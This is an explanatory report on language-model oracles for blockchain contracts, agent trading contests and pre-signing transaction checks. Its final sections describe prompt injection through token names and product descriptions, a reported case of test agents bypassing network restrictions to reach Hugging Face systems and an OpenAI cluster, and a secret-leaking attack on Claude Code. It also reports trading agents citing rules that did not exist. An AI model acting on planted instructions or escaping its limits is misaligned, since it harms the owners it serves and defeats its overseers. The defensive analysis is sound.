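Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* reports the best-known early test, in which GPT-4o was 89.3% accurate overall, with 99.7% on sports, 85.0% on cryptocurrency and 84.3% on politics. Each market in the test had a trading volume above $100,000. Such markets attract a lot of news coverage, so the result probably overstates the model's accuracy. Kota adds that the test did not exclude events the model might have seen in training.

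UMA (2025) ran its Optimistic Truth Bot alongside human proposers on more than 3,000 markets, without letting it post answers on the blockchain. The bot was right about 78% of the time, or 75% according to Allen and colleagues. On questions with a clear "yes" or "no", it was right 95% of the time. UMA attributes the gap to having designed the bot to withhold answers it could not fully defend. An earlier UMA prototype was right only about 60% of the time, according to UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025).

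Allen and colleagues compare the bot's accuracy with an accuracy of 98.2% for human-provided answers, but UMA's original figure is the share of answers that nobody disputed. An undisputed answer can still be wrong if nobody checked it. More than 80% of the disputes concern answers that came too early, so only about 0.4% of all answers are disputed because of their content. People were probably more accurate than the 2025 bot, but these figures don't show by how much.

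Two studies from 2026 used somewhat newer models. Kota tested DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and an OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-5 Nano in the text but GPT-4o in the results. Individually, they scored between 81.2% and 82.4%. Kota's questions included less prominent events, and every model had to work from the same fixed set of articles, so these scores don't show that models had got worse since Chainlink's test.

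*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models with web search on harder cases, 259 disputed Polymarket markets. Each model settled every market three times, and the researchers took its majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA's final decision in 89.6% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.0% and GPT-4o in 78.4%. The researchers told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision, but a model that ignored this instruction could have found reports of the outcome, which would inflate its score.

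Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. Error rates are probably lower now, especially for errors caused by misreading a source. A better model helps less when the search has missed the key article, though it may be more likely to detect that something is missing.

### Which questions fail

The Powell error began with the search. In another case, Kota asked whether the S&P 500 share index would exceed 6,699.99 between March 2025 and January 2026. It did, but all ten sources were forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The three models correctly reasoned that a forecast does not prove an event, but then treated the absence of a report as proof that the index had not exceeded that level.

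Models can also misread the question. One market asked whether the word "Star" appeared in the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album. One model treated "Star" as a performer's name and found nobody by that name on the album, while the other two reported that the word was missing from the articles.

A third kind of error came from excessive caution. The question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. According to the sources, the House of Representatives' bill would cut about $625 billion and the Senate's version would cut over $200 billion more. All three models judged that the total would probably pass the threshold, but they answered "no" because no article confirmed that a bill had become law.

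In all four cases the right answer was "yes" and the models returned "no". Kota chose the cases as illustrations, so they don't establish how often errors are false negatives. But an insurance oracle that treats missing evidence as a "no" would reject valid claims whenever the paperwork was incomplete. The contract should accept a third answer, such as "not enough evidence", and specify what happens in that case.

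Questions about counting and timing are difficult for a more practical reason. Few readers want to know how many times a politician said "steel mill" at a rally, so journalists rarely publish the count, and the oracle has to find the right recording, get a good transcript and count for itself. UMA's bot was right on only 72% of these "mention markets", even excluding those that resolved as too early. Chainlink gives the similar example of whether Elon Musk tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March.

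Sports questions are easier because a league publishes an official result at a known time. In Kota's test, the best method scored 92.9% on sports, 66.1% on cryptocurrency and 58.0% on companies, although there were only 59 cryptocurrency questions and 50 about companies. Many of the cryptocurrency failures were probably avoidable, because a question about a price at a given minute needs a price database, and news articles are a poor substitute. UMA's bot writes a short program to query such a database, and it scored 99.3% on sports and asset prices combined.

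### Asking several models

An obvious remedy is to ask three models and take the majority answer. If each is right 82% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 ≈ 0.91

because either all three must be right or exactly two of them. Kota's three models achieved only 82.9% by majority vote. Weighting the votes by confidence raised this to 83.4%, just twelve more correct answers than the best single model, a gain so small that it could be chance.

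The models' errors were strongly correlated. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. The majority vote produced about 203 wrong answers, and all three models agreed on about 114 of them, so no vote among them could have corrected those errors. Since all the models in this test read the same articles, separate searches might have made their errors less alike. However, Chainlink doubts that combining models alone is enough, because models increasingly share training data and may share its biases.

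Kota also let the models read one another's reasoning and reconsider their answers. Accuracy in this version was only 76.1%, which Kota attributes to confident models that led others to abandon correct answers. The counts don't support this explanation, because the models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. Nearly all of the gap between the two runs must therefore have existed before the debate began, so something else must have differed between them. The experiment doesn't establish that debate reduces accuracy, but it also gives no reason to use it.

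GenLayer, a blockchain designed for contracts that can call language models and read web pages, validates transactions by checking whether models agree on the result. One validator, the leader, runs the contract with its model and proposes a result. Other validators use their own models to judge whether the result meets a standard that the contract's developer wrote. The wording doesn't have to match, so two different descriptions of the same damaged roof can count as agreement. If a majority accepts, the result stands unless someone appeals, which brings in more validators.

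This removes the need for identical outputs, and no single operator chooses the answer. But a majority of models can be wrong together, as Kota's were, and adding validators on appeal helps little if they run similar models or find the same incomplete articles. The developer's standard can also be so loose that it lets a bad answer through, or so strict that it may prevent honest validators from agreeing.

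### When to pay for a human check

The simplest way to tolerate errors is to use the oracle only for small sums. Suppose a human review costs $20 and catches every error, and each error would otherwise lose the whole payout. Review is worth its cost when the error rate times the payout exceeds $20, so the break-even payout is $20 divided by the error rate. That is about $187 at GPT-4o's overall error rate of 10.7%, and about $6,667 at its 0.3% error rate on sports. If the reviewer catches only half of the errors, both thresholds double.

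The relevant payout is all the money that depends on the answer, which may be more than the requesting contract holds. Answers on a blockchain are public, and Allen and colleagues warn that a copycat market can use them without paying. An oracle might skip review because a market holds only $100, while another contract settles $100,000 on the same answer.

A more selective approach is to send only doubtful questions to a person. Although voting barely improved Kota's answers, disagreement among the models was a good warning that an answer might be wrong. The table groups the questions by whether the models agreed and whether their average confidence was above the median of 0.91, and applies the $20 calculation to each group.

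| Models' answers | Share of questions | Error rate | Review pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree, high confidence | 47% | 2.1% | $939 |
| All agree, lower confidence | 35% | 24.6% | $81 |
| One disagrees | 18% | 42.2% | $47 |

If the contract accepts every majority answer to 1,000 such questions, about 171 will be wrong. If it accepts only the confident, unanimous answers, about ten will be wrong, and people will have to review the other 526 questions at a cost of $10,520. That is roughly $65 for each error avoided, assuming the reviewers make no errors. Kota set the confidence cut-off using the same questions that produced these error rates, so an operator should test it on new questions first. A different model could also report confidence differently.

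*Inside UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot* (UMA, 2025) describes an overseer, a component that rejects the bot's answer if the market price implies at least 85% confidence in the opposite outcome. After four failed attempts, the bot marks the question "Too Early", waits five minutes and starts again. This is an easy way to catch a faulty data feed, but it lets the price of a bet influence the decision about who won it. In a thinly traded market, someone might push the price far enough to delay a correct answer.

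A human dispute process accepts most answers quickly and sends only the contested ones to people. It catches an error only if someone notices in time and risks a bond, and it makes everyone wait, including those with correct answers. Models also can't reliably predict which markets will need it. Wen and colleagues showed four models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had later gone to a dispute. The best model guessed correctly 57% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

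Unclear questions also cause disputes. A Polymarket question with over $200 million in trading volume asked whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Traders disputed both "yes" and "no", and UMA's voters settled on "no", which drew many complaints about subjective judgement and concentrated voting power. The market needed a definition of "suit" from the start, because neither a model nor a voter could fairly supply one after people had bet. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, written by a developer of such oracles, argues that ambiguity should be fixed with more precise wording and that better oracle design can address manipulation. Wen and colleagues put more weight on outside events, such as conflicting reports and late confirmation.

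Cases like this also limit what a score in Wen and colleagues' test can mean. A model that answers "no" to the suit question agrees with UMA, but that doesn't necessarily make its answer correct.

### Proving which model ran

These error rates apply only if the oracle's operator ran the stated model on the stated evidence. An operator could use a cheaper model to save money, or invent an answer that suits its own bets. Allen and colleagues compare the main ways to prevent this.

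With secure hardware (a trusted execution environment), the blockchain stores cryptographic fingerprints of the agreed model and the input, and the contract checks the hardware's signature on the result. This is the most practical method for large models because it adds little running time. Users have to trust the hardware and make some assumptions about its operator.

When someone challenges a result, the contract has to settle the dispute without re-running the whole model. Both sides have kept a fingerprint of the computer's memory after each step, and each submits the one from the midpoint. If the two match, the disagreement lies in the second half of the computation; otherwise it lies in the first. Repeating this about 20 times narrows a million steps to a single instruction, which the contract can execute itself. The side that got it wrong loses its deposit.

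This works well for ordinary programs but is awkward for AI models. Updating the fingerprint adds work every time the program writes to memory, and large models write constantly. Two computers can also run the same model correctly and get different results. Processors round decimal numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the final digits, and different processors use different orders. A system called Verde makes every processor use the same order of operations so that the results match exactly. Another, TAO, lets each processor work normally and accepts differences within limits that its designers measured in advance. With either system, the payment waits until the challenge period ends, and someone must be willing to re-run the model.

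With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator publishes the answer, fingerprints of the model and input, and a proof that the model produced that answer from that input. The contract can check the proof immediately and with little computation, without trusting any hardware. Producing the proof takes orders of magnitude longer than running the model, and long inputs make this worse. Most of these systems also round the model's decimal numbers, so the answer they prove can differ from the one the original model would give. Allen and colleagues regard proof systems for language models as early-stage infrastructure.

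A newer method, the statistical proof, adds only milliseconds. The operator commits to a record of all the model's internal activity, and the verifier checks a random path through it. This can expose an operator who has substituted another model, but it does not yet fully protect against one who fabricates the whole record.

The added expense depends on how much the original answer costs. Kota puts the cost of UMA's bot at roughly half a cent per question. A 7% overhead for secure hardware would add a few hundredths of a cent. A proof that multiplied the cost by a thousand would bring it to $5, still less than the $20 review. That price would hardly matter for a question worth $10,000, but the waiting time might. For a language model of useful size, the proof may not be feasible at all.

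These methods also require access to the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. An oracle operator who calls a company's model over the internet doesn't have the weights, and can prove at most that the reply came from that company's server. Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs can confirm that a model examined Bob's photographs while keeping them secret, but outsiders who can't see the photographs can't dispute the model's assessment of the roof.

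Even with flawless proofs, Kota's three models would still have given the wrong answer about Glen Powell.

### Automated parameters in lending

Lending platforms use oracles that return a number instead of a verdict. Chaos Labs and BGD Labs' *Chaos Risk Agents* (2025) lists five kinds of these oracles in use at Aave. They adjusted borrowing rates, limits on deposits and loans, price caps for certain tokens, and liquidation terms for other tokens.

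The same proposal introduced the "Risk Agents" that apply these numbers. A Risk Agent is a small smart contract, not an AI model. Software outside the blockchain first computes a recommended value. A shared contract, the Agent Hub, then checks the update against general rules, such as the minimum delay between updates. The Risk Agent for that parameter then checks the value against its own limits, such as a permitted range, and writes it into Aave. Each Risk Agent can change only what its task requires, and Aave's governance can revoke its permission.

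The wrongful liquidations of 10 March 2026 happened despite such limits. They involved wstETH, whose value in ether slowly rises as staking rewards accumulate. Aave caps the exchange rate so that nobody can inflate it and borrow against the inflated value. The cap is a stored past rate plus an allowance for growth since the date of that rate.

According to Chaos Labs' post-mortem, the stored rate was 1.1572, and the software was supposed to replace it with 1.2282, the true rate seven days earlier. But a safety rule limited increases to 3% every three days, so the stored rate rose only to 1.1572 × 1.03 ≈ 1.1919. The software still set the date to seven days earlier, as if the whole update had gone through. Seven days of growth from 1.1919 gave a cap of about 1.1939. This was below the market rate, so it forced Aave's valuation down.

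The 3% rule, meant to prevent damage, helped cause it because it limited the rate but not the date, and the two only made sense together. LlamaRisk reports that this was the first update from a newly deployed Risk Agent, and that a trial run on a copy of the blockchain would have exposed the fault. A simple comparison between the new cap and the current rate would also have exposed it. In its reply to the community, Chaos Labs said it did run simulations and rule-based checks, but they had not covered a stored rate more than a year out of date. It promised to add the comparison.

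The post-mortems describe fixed formulas, not an AI model. Proof of execution would not have helped, because the software could have run as written and still produced the mismatched pair. A learned system such as Auto.gov would need the same final check on the resulting price even more, because its designers cannot list in advance every value it might choose.

LlamaRisk could see the numbers that reached the blockchain but not the code that computed them. Two weeks before the liquidations, it had reported that another of Aave's risk oracles was departing from its published specification. When demand for ether surged in February, that oracle lowered an interest-rate parameter it should have raised, and kept it below the stated minimum for more than 125 hours.

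Chaos Labs' risk oracles have published nothing since 8 April 2026. LlamaRisk's *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* explains that people took over the work, and that changes made through the main fast channel now need approval from both LlamaRisk and Aave Labs. In June, LlamaRisk proposed automating part of the work again, for tokens whose discount shrinks as they approach a maturity date. Under the plan, Aave's governance would own every contract, the risk manager could only propose values, and the blockchain would record each tuning decision.

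## Turning an owner's instructions into transactions

A spending limit restricts what an agent can do, but the agent still has to work out what its owner wants. In *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) examine this step in DX Terminal Pro, a trading contest that their company, DX Research Group, ran on the Base blockchain in February and March 2026.

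Owners put about 5,000 ETH into 3,505 smart-contract wallets, called vaults, each with its own agent. For 21 days the agents traded 12 memecoins, tokens whose prices depend mostly on public attention. Every swap cost 2.3% in fees, so buying a token and selling it at the same price lost about 4.5%. All the agents used the same model, Qwen3-235B, and the same prompt template, and the company changed neither during the contest. Owners could not choose trades, but they could set a strategy, withdraw unspent ETH, pause the agent or close the vault.

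### One decision, from settings to settlement

Owners gave instructions in two ways. Five sliders, each running from 1 to 5, covered trading activity, appetite for risk, trade size, holding time and diversification. Owners could also write strategies in ordinary language and give each one a priority and an expiry date. Suppose Bob sets trading activity to 2 and writes a high-priority strategy: "Sell half my FEET if it falls 20% below what I paid." (FEET was one of the tokens.) About every five minutes, his agent goes through this cycle:

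1. The software reads Bob's current sliders and strategies from the blockchain.
2. A template assembles the prompt. It combines fixed trading rules with market data, Bob's instructions, his balances and average purchase prices, his trading limits and the agent's recent decisions. Some sentences appear only for certain settings. An owner who wants frequent trading but long holding times, for example, gets a note telling the agent to look for purchases actively and then hold them patiently.
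3. The model sorts each high-priority strategy into one of four types: act now, act when something happens, obey a restriction, or hold. Bob's strategy is of the second type. While FEET is down only 12%, the agent keeps watching it and otherwise trades according to the sliders.
4. When FEET is down 21%, the model returns a single tool call to sell, with a short reason. In every cycle it must choose exactly one of three actions: buy, sell, or record an observation, which means doing nothing.
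5. Ordinary code checks the call. It rejects unknown tokens, amounts above the balance, badly formed calls, and trades that exceed Bob's limits on size or slippage (the gap between the expected and the actual price).
6. The agent's operator account sends the swap to the exchange. A log links the result to the prompt that led to it.

Instructions can conflict, so the prompt ranked them. Hard limits came first, followed by high-priority strategies that called for a trade, medium-priority strategies, the sliders, and low-priority suggestions. The sliders were only guidance. For instance, the trade-size slider guided how much the model spent, but a high-priority strategy could override it. A separate maximum, between 5% and 100% of the available ETH, applied whatever the model decided.

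### Five misreadings found before launch

The team revised the prompt 24 times in about three weeks before the launch. It ran groups of about 2,000 test agents and replayed 3,000 saved situations with different versions of the prompt. To find out why the agents acted as they did, it had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, label 4,900 of their written explanations. Several of the figures below therefore measure what the agents wrote, which may differ from what determined their decisions.

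In 57% of sell decisions, agents cited rules that did not exist, such as "Rule A" or "Hierarchy rule #2". The prompt contained law-like wording and listed the agent's past decisions, which the model could mistake for precedents. The rate fell to 3% after the team removed the law-like wording, told the agents that past decisions showed what they had done and not what they should do, and banned invented thresholds and named rules.

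The problem persisted in the live contest. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, a follow-up by Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), reports fabrication in 13.3% of trades at first, falling to 6.1% over three weeks, and in 41% to 54% of observations throughout. The 13.3% and 6.1% rates cover all trades, while the earlier rates covered only sales, so they don't prove that the fix wore off. An invented reason for doing nothing incurs no fee, but it could still stop Bob's agent from selling when he had told it to.

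The effect of fees depended on where the prompt mentioned them. When the sentence "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" was in the eighth paragraph, 3% of explanations cited fees. With the same model, wording and market, the figure rose to 74% after the team moved the sentence to the first paragraph.

A higher figure was not necessarily better, because an agent that ignores the fee will trade too often, while one that reads about it first may hardly trade at all. At one stage, fees were the main reason for 32.5% of the agents' decisions to do nothing. After the team described the fee alongside the tokens' typical daily price moves of 10% to 50%, that share fell below 10%.

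The order of the instructions also affected whether agents acted on their owners' strategies. In one version, the exceptions for high-priority strategies came after general advice on how often to trade, and that advice still blocked action in 68.6% of observations. An agent could have followed the advice over Bob's instruction to sell because the advice came first. The team fixed this by moving the exceptions ahead of the advice.

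Omissions from the prompt can matter as much. On the company's next platform, the prompt listed the three tokens that had risen most. In the follow-up, Barton and colleagues estimate that agents picked the third-ranked token 1.75 times as often as the unlisted fourth, although market conditions for the two were similar.

The model also treated rough numbers as rules. To slow down cautious agents, the team had suggested a minimum share of cycles that agents at each activity level should spend observing, but the model treated these minimums as targets. Agents at level 5, the most active setting, then traded in only 8.3% of cycles, compared with 10.7% at level 3 and 12.9% at level 4. Replacing the percentages with comparative language restored the intended order. Similarly, some agents treated "allocate up to 33%" as an instruction to hold exactly a third of their money in each token, and rebalanced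 toward that share every five minutes.

Agents also began to base trades on how much time had passed. One agent's stated reason was that its last trade "was 6 ticks ago" (a tick is one five-minute cycle). The team banned trading at fixed intervals and filtered repeated observations out of the agents' memory. It reports that the habit became less common, but gives no rate. The final prompt still told agents to wait eight ticks before buying back a token they had just sold, so the model had to treat elapsed time as a restriction but not as a reason to trade.

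The last misreading concerned a contest rule. The organisers occasionally eliminated the token with the lowest market value, used the money in its trading pool to buy the leading token, and compensated the eliminated token's holders in proportion to their holdings. Holding a token called DOGPANTS through its collapse could therefore pay better than selling it. But the prompt described the price crash before the payout, and test agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours. The team rewrote the prompt to explain the payout first, without telling the agents what to do. In the affected test group, the share of capital invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0%.

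This was a large change in behaviour, but investing more does not necessarily produce better returns. In the live contest, the median vault returned 0.492 times what its owner put in, and 16.2% of vaults made a profit. When most tokens are falling, an agent that invests more of its owner's money will usually lose more of it.

### What a 99.9% success rate leaves out

The company reports that 99.9% of transactions settled, but this figure covers only those that had already passed the policy check and gone to the blockchain. If the model proposed 1,000 trades and the check rejected 300, the rate would still be 99.9% if 699 of the remaining 700 settled. In the follow-up, Barton and colleagues list the figure's single internal source as one of the study's limitations.

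The figure also doesn't measure whether a trade followed the owner's instructions. If Bob's agent misread "20% below what I paid" as "20% below yesterday's price", it could sell his FEET far too early. The token, the amount and the slippage would all be acceptable, so the sale would settle and count as a success. A purchase made during one of the contest's buying waves would also count as a success, however badly the token did afterwards.

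An outside benchmark, *Intent2Tx*, gives some idea of how often a working transaction does the wrong thing. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) took real Ethereum transactions and had a model write a plausible request for each one, such as "Swap 100 USDT for some Pepe". They asked 16 models to turn the requests back into transactions. They ran each result on a copy of the blockchain from just before the original transaction and compared the changes in balances with those the original produced.

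When the prompt included three similar examples, GPT-5.2's transactions ran in 74.4% of cases and had the right effect in 69.7%, so about one in 16 of the transactions that ran did not do what the request called for. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate of correct effects, at 70.6%. Without examples, no model exceeded 62%.

Newer models would probably do better. Some failures may also have come from requests that were too vague to identify the original transaction. But the benchmark covers lending, staking, voting and many other kinds of contract, so it is a better guide to how an open-ended agent would perform than a contest with 12 tokens and three possible actions.

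### How well owners controlled their agents

In the live contest, all five sliders changed behaviour in the intended direction. Agents at the lowest activity level traded in 2.8% of cycles, and those at the highest in 16.8%. Trade size rose from about 2% of the available ETH at level 1 to about 95% at level 5. The sliders for holding time and diversification had weaker effects because safety rules in the prompt also influenced those decisions.

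Sliders and written strategies sometimes conflicted. The follow-up by Barton and colleagues found that, at the lowest activity level, insistent strategy text raised the share of cycles with a trade only from 1.51% to 3.95%. On the company's next platform, which had the same five sliders, the text routinely overrode them, and agents traded far more often than their owners had set. Since owners treat a slider as a commitment, a designer has to decide which instruction takes priority and tell owners.

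Owners who gave concrete instructions, specifying exit conditions or changes to settings, made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. (The follow-up repeats the figure of 4.2 but compares these owners with "the median".) Among the 87 owners who never chatted with their agent and used only the sliders and strategy forms, 41% made a profit, the highest share of any active group.

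These results are observational. Owners chose how to write their instructions, and experienced traders may write more precisely as well as trade better. An exit condition also takes money out of a falling token, which would have helped in this contest even if the agents had understood vague instructions perfectly. The 41% amounts to about 36 people, and singling out the best of several groups makes luck a more likely factor. Barton and colleagues conclude only that concrete instructions translated into behaviour more reliably than vague requests for performance.

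### The model or the system around it

Barton and colleagues argue that reliability comes mainly from the harness, the system around the model, including the prompt, tools, memory and checks. In a separate internal test, they measured how often a system built a correct swap on Ethereum. Claude 4 succeeded 87% of the time in May 2025, and Claude 4.6 96% in March 2026. With the company's harness added, the success rate was 99.9%.

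These results amount to 130, 40 and 1 failures per 1,000 swaps. The newer model removed 90 failures, and the harness removed 39 of the remaining 40. The test did not include the older model with the harness, so the results are not enough to tell which matters more. The harness also had rules for retrying, so it may have been able to attempt each swap more than once.

The contest cannot settle it either, because every agent used the same model. In the follow-up, Barton and colleagues replayed 416 trading situations with three models and found no measurable difference in how well the models decided. But when they forced the models to trade, the choices were about as good as chance. The test may show only that none of the models could predict these prices, which has little bearing on how accurately each would follow an instruction.

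In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested four agent designs with five models on two stocks and two cryptocurrencies, and found that the design affected results more than the model did. Some designs were deliberately more aggressive than others, so we would expect their returns to differ. The model could also make a large difference, as when one design gained 40.8% on Tesla shares with GPT-4.1 but only 10.6% with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

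*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested how well four models followed instructions at a simulated bank. Each model handled 156 customer cases in each of five harnesses, and its actions were checked against the bank's rules. Averaged over the models, the share of cases handled correctly ranged from 87.3% in the worst harness to 92.1% in the best. The gap was 11.5 percentage points for one model and less than two for another. In the best harness, a second copy of the same model reviewed each action, which cut rule violations from 9.6% to 6.4%.

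None of the five harnesses fixed the rules that required counting days, such as a customer's right to withdraw from a loan within 14 days, and all of them left the counting to the model. The models were moderate in size and ran with reasoning switched off, so stronger ones might count correctly, but ordinary code could do the counting for any model.

Coding agents provide the strongest counter-evidence. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used harnesses, then repeated the runs. On hard tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same harness. There were exceptions. One harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another.

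These findings are consistent with the contest results. Liu and Han compared three finished products, whereas DX Research Group compared early drafts of its prompt with corrected ones. A faulty prompt can make a good model behave badly, so repairing it brings large gains, but replacing one sound harness with another may gain very little.

The company's replay tests are good evidence for the narrower point because they changed only the prompt and kept the situations the same. The broader claim, that the model matters less than its surroundings, rests on one venue, one model in live use, and the company's own measurements of its product. An owner would be justified in fixing the harness first, but not in assuming that any model will work.

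### Writing a mandate that code can check

An agent in the contest could only buy, sell or do nothing, so it could not ask its owner what an instruction meant. In the tests for *AM-Bench* (2026), agents could ask for clarification but seldom did when their instructions left out a constraint, and unclear constraints made them less likely to comply. The harness also affects how often an agent asks. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports that the same model asked a question in 31.8% of runs in one harness and 10.5% in another.

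The same study found that agents were most likely to act on the wrong thing, or on too much, when the instruction did not name its target. Vague wording about the action did less harm when there was only one possible target. For a payment, this suggests that Bob should specify the exact address and token before refining the rest of the instruction.

Bob could ask a model to turn his instructions into enforceable rules, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that existing systems typically leave this translation to a model call that nobody validates. If the model mistranslates an instruction, the policy check would enforce the wrong rule every time. Bob needs to read the rules himself before they take effect.

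When an instruction is still ambiguous, a strict reading is usually safer. *ContextCov* (2026) describes a tool that reads instructions to coding agents this way. Given "Use pnpm", which names a program for installing software, the tool blocks three competing programs everywhere. Whoever wrote the instruction may have meant something narrower and can then add exceptions. Strict readings also suit payments, because Bob can approve a blocked payment later but may never recover a wrong one.

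*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes writing such rules as a mandate, a set of permissions with an expiry date and the owner's digital signature. Each permission specifies a tool, limits on its inputs, any quota, and whether the action runs automatically, needs a person's confirmation or is forbidden. Code rejects any action the mandate does not permit, without using an AI model. Racioppi has reported no test results so far and acknowledges that a permitted action can still be a bad idea.

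Summer Yue's email agent broke a limit after losing the instruction, but an instruction that stays in the prompt can also have little effect. On the company's second platform, agents traded with borrowed money and risked liquidation. In the follow-up, Barton and colleagues report that, to make them more careful, agents were required to calculate before each trade how far the price could move before liquidation. Agents did the calculation in 45% of cases but didn't reduce the size of their trades. By contrast, the researchers estimate that automatically closing each position at a fixed loss or gain would have improved the result by 0.39 percentage points per position, although the agents would still have lost money overall.

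Code should enforce expiry dates too. One agent on that platform opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its owner had deleted, and was still citing the text three weeks later.

Bob's original mandate was "Pay Alice when the roof is done, if the bill looks fair." If Alice has quoted him $8,000, he could rewrite it like this:

| Bob's words | Checkable condition | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
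| "Pay" | One USDC transfer before 30 June, with no approvals or other transactions | Wallet code |
| "Alice" | Only to the address that Bob confirmed with her in person, whatever the invoice gives | Wallet code |
| "when the roof is done" | A report with a valid digital signature from a surveyor Bob has named, stating that the work at his address is complete | The policy check verifies the signature and the standard fields |
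| "if the bill looks fair" | A total of no more than $8,400, which is the quote plus 5%, and no items outside the quote | Wallet code caps the total, and the model compares the items |
| (nothing) | If a condition fails or the evidence is unclear, pay nothing and ask Bob | The policy check, by default |

This is a one-off permission, separate from any cap on routine payments. Bob now relies on another person to judge whether the work is "done", and he has had to decide what "fair" means before seeing the bill. If Alice finds rotten beams and charges $9,500, the agent will stop and ask him, even if the extra work is reasonable.

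He can test the conditions before any money is at stake. No payment should result from an invoice for $8,401, a second copy of an invoice the agent has already paid, a report from an unknown surveyor or an email giving a new address for Alice. The model still has to decide whether the items on the invoice match the quote. If it wrongly accepts an extra charge, the cap keeps the total to no more than $400 above Alice's quote.

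## Checking a transaction before it executes

Bob's rewritten mandate specifies what a payment to Alice must look like. Suppose he also lets his agent trade, and it proposes to exchange 10,000 USDC for WETH, a token that anyone can swap one-for-one for ETH. Software has to check whether the trade is safe before signing it, but the trade executes some seconds later, and other people can change the state of the blockchain before then.

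### How a transaction can cause harm

The simplest cause of a bad transaction is an honest mistake, such as Lobstar Wilde giving away its whole balance. Prompt injection is deliberate. *SoK* (2026), a security survey of agents that buy and trade, lists many places where an attacker can plant instructions, including news articles, social media posts, token names, contract descriptions, transaction memos and messages from other agents. Anyone can create and name a token, so an agent may read an attacker's text just by looking up what is for sale. The attacker can profit directly from the trade that follows. If the text gets into the agent's stored memory, it can also affect later sessions, and the change may be too gradual for the owner to notice.

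Digital signatures don't protect against manipulation that happens before signing. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes attacks on Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses signed mandates to make purchases verifiable. In one attack, instructions hidden in product descriptions changed how the agent ranked the products. The signature was still valid, even though the choice was not what the buyer wanted.

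A contract can also do something other than what its name suggests. *WalletProbe* (2025), a study of 39 browser wallets and security tools, identified 7,049 contracts with inviting function names such as "claimRewards" that took money and gave nothing back. Victims lost over $15.5 million in 36,019 transactions. The study also counted 210,307 tokens, created in 11 months of 2024, with the same names as widely traded ones. An agent that chooses a token by name could easily buy the wrong one. Legitimate contracts are at risk too, because AI models are getting better at finding their flaws. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 recent contract vulnerabilities in a simulated test.

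The remaining cause is state drift, a change in the blockchain's state between checking a transaction and executing it. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) gives several ways an attacker can cause it. A trader who sees the pending order can sandwich it between two of their own trades. The administrator of a contract that forwards its calls to code stored elsewhere can switch it to different code. The owner of a token that charges a fee on each transfer can raise the fee. Drift also happens without an attacker, because ordinary trades move prices.

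### Treating the agent as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, by security researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations, argues that training models to be harder to fool cannot be enough to prevent these dangers. It proposes treating the model the way an operating system treats an application, which may request anything but cannot grant itself permission. Every request must pass through a separate program, the reference monitor, which checks it against a fixed policy that nothing the agent reads can loosen.

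A language model receives Bob's instructions and the text of an invoice as one stream of words. Developers have marked the untrusted parts and trained models not to obey them, but persistent attackers have kept finding ways around this. A monitor outside the model works the same way whether a bad request comes from an attacker, a misunderstanding or a model with aims of its own. People can also read its rules and test them against a specification. Narrowing the permitted actions never allows something that was already forbidden, whereas retraining a model might.

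Critics object that a sufficiently capable agent will break through any confinement, and a recent case supports them. In internal tests at OpenAI, with some safeguards switched off, agents got around network restrictions by using a shared service meant for installing software. They compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes these breaches to incomplete control. The restrictions blocked direct connections, but the service could still make requests on the agents' behalf.

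That explains the failure but doesn't make the next one much less likely, because a large computer network has many indirect routes. A wallet is easier to monitor. Its assets move only with a valid signature or under a permission someone granted earlier, so a monitor that controls the signing key covers most routes. Gong likewise recommends putting hard limits as close to the wallet as possible, but would leave judgements such as whether a supplier is suitable off the blockchain, where institutions can also keep their policies private.

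### What each check can miss

Four kinds of check are available for a proposed transaction:

| Check | What it examines | When it runs | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Contracts, functions and recipients | Before signing | Harm done through a permitted contract |
| Simulation | The transaction's effects on a copy of the blockchain | Before signing | Changes that happen after the simulation |
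| Second model | Whether the transaction fits the task | Before signing | Convincing fakes, and later changes |
| Post-conditions | The actual result | During execution | Harm that the conditions don't cover |

An allowlist confirms that the agent is using a familiar contract, but the contract's code can change before the transaction executes. If Bob approves an upgradeable trading pool on Monday and its administrator replaces the code on Tuesday, the address still matches the list. An attacker can also use a permitted action for an unexpected purpose. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on the coding tool Claude Code, which required approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for one simple network command. A planted instruction could make the tool leak secrets through that command.

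A list of known bad addresses gives much weaker protection than an allowlist. In the *WalletProbe* study, 29 wallets gave no warning about known phishing addresses. Ten could recognise some, but seven of them caught an average of only 8.56%, and none of the seven flagged an address reported within the previous two months.

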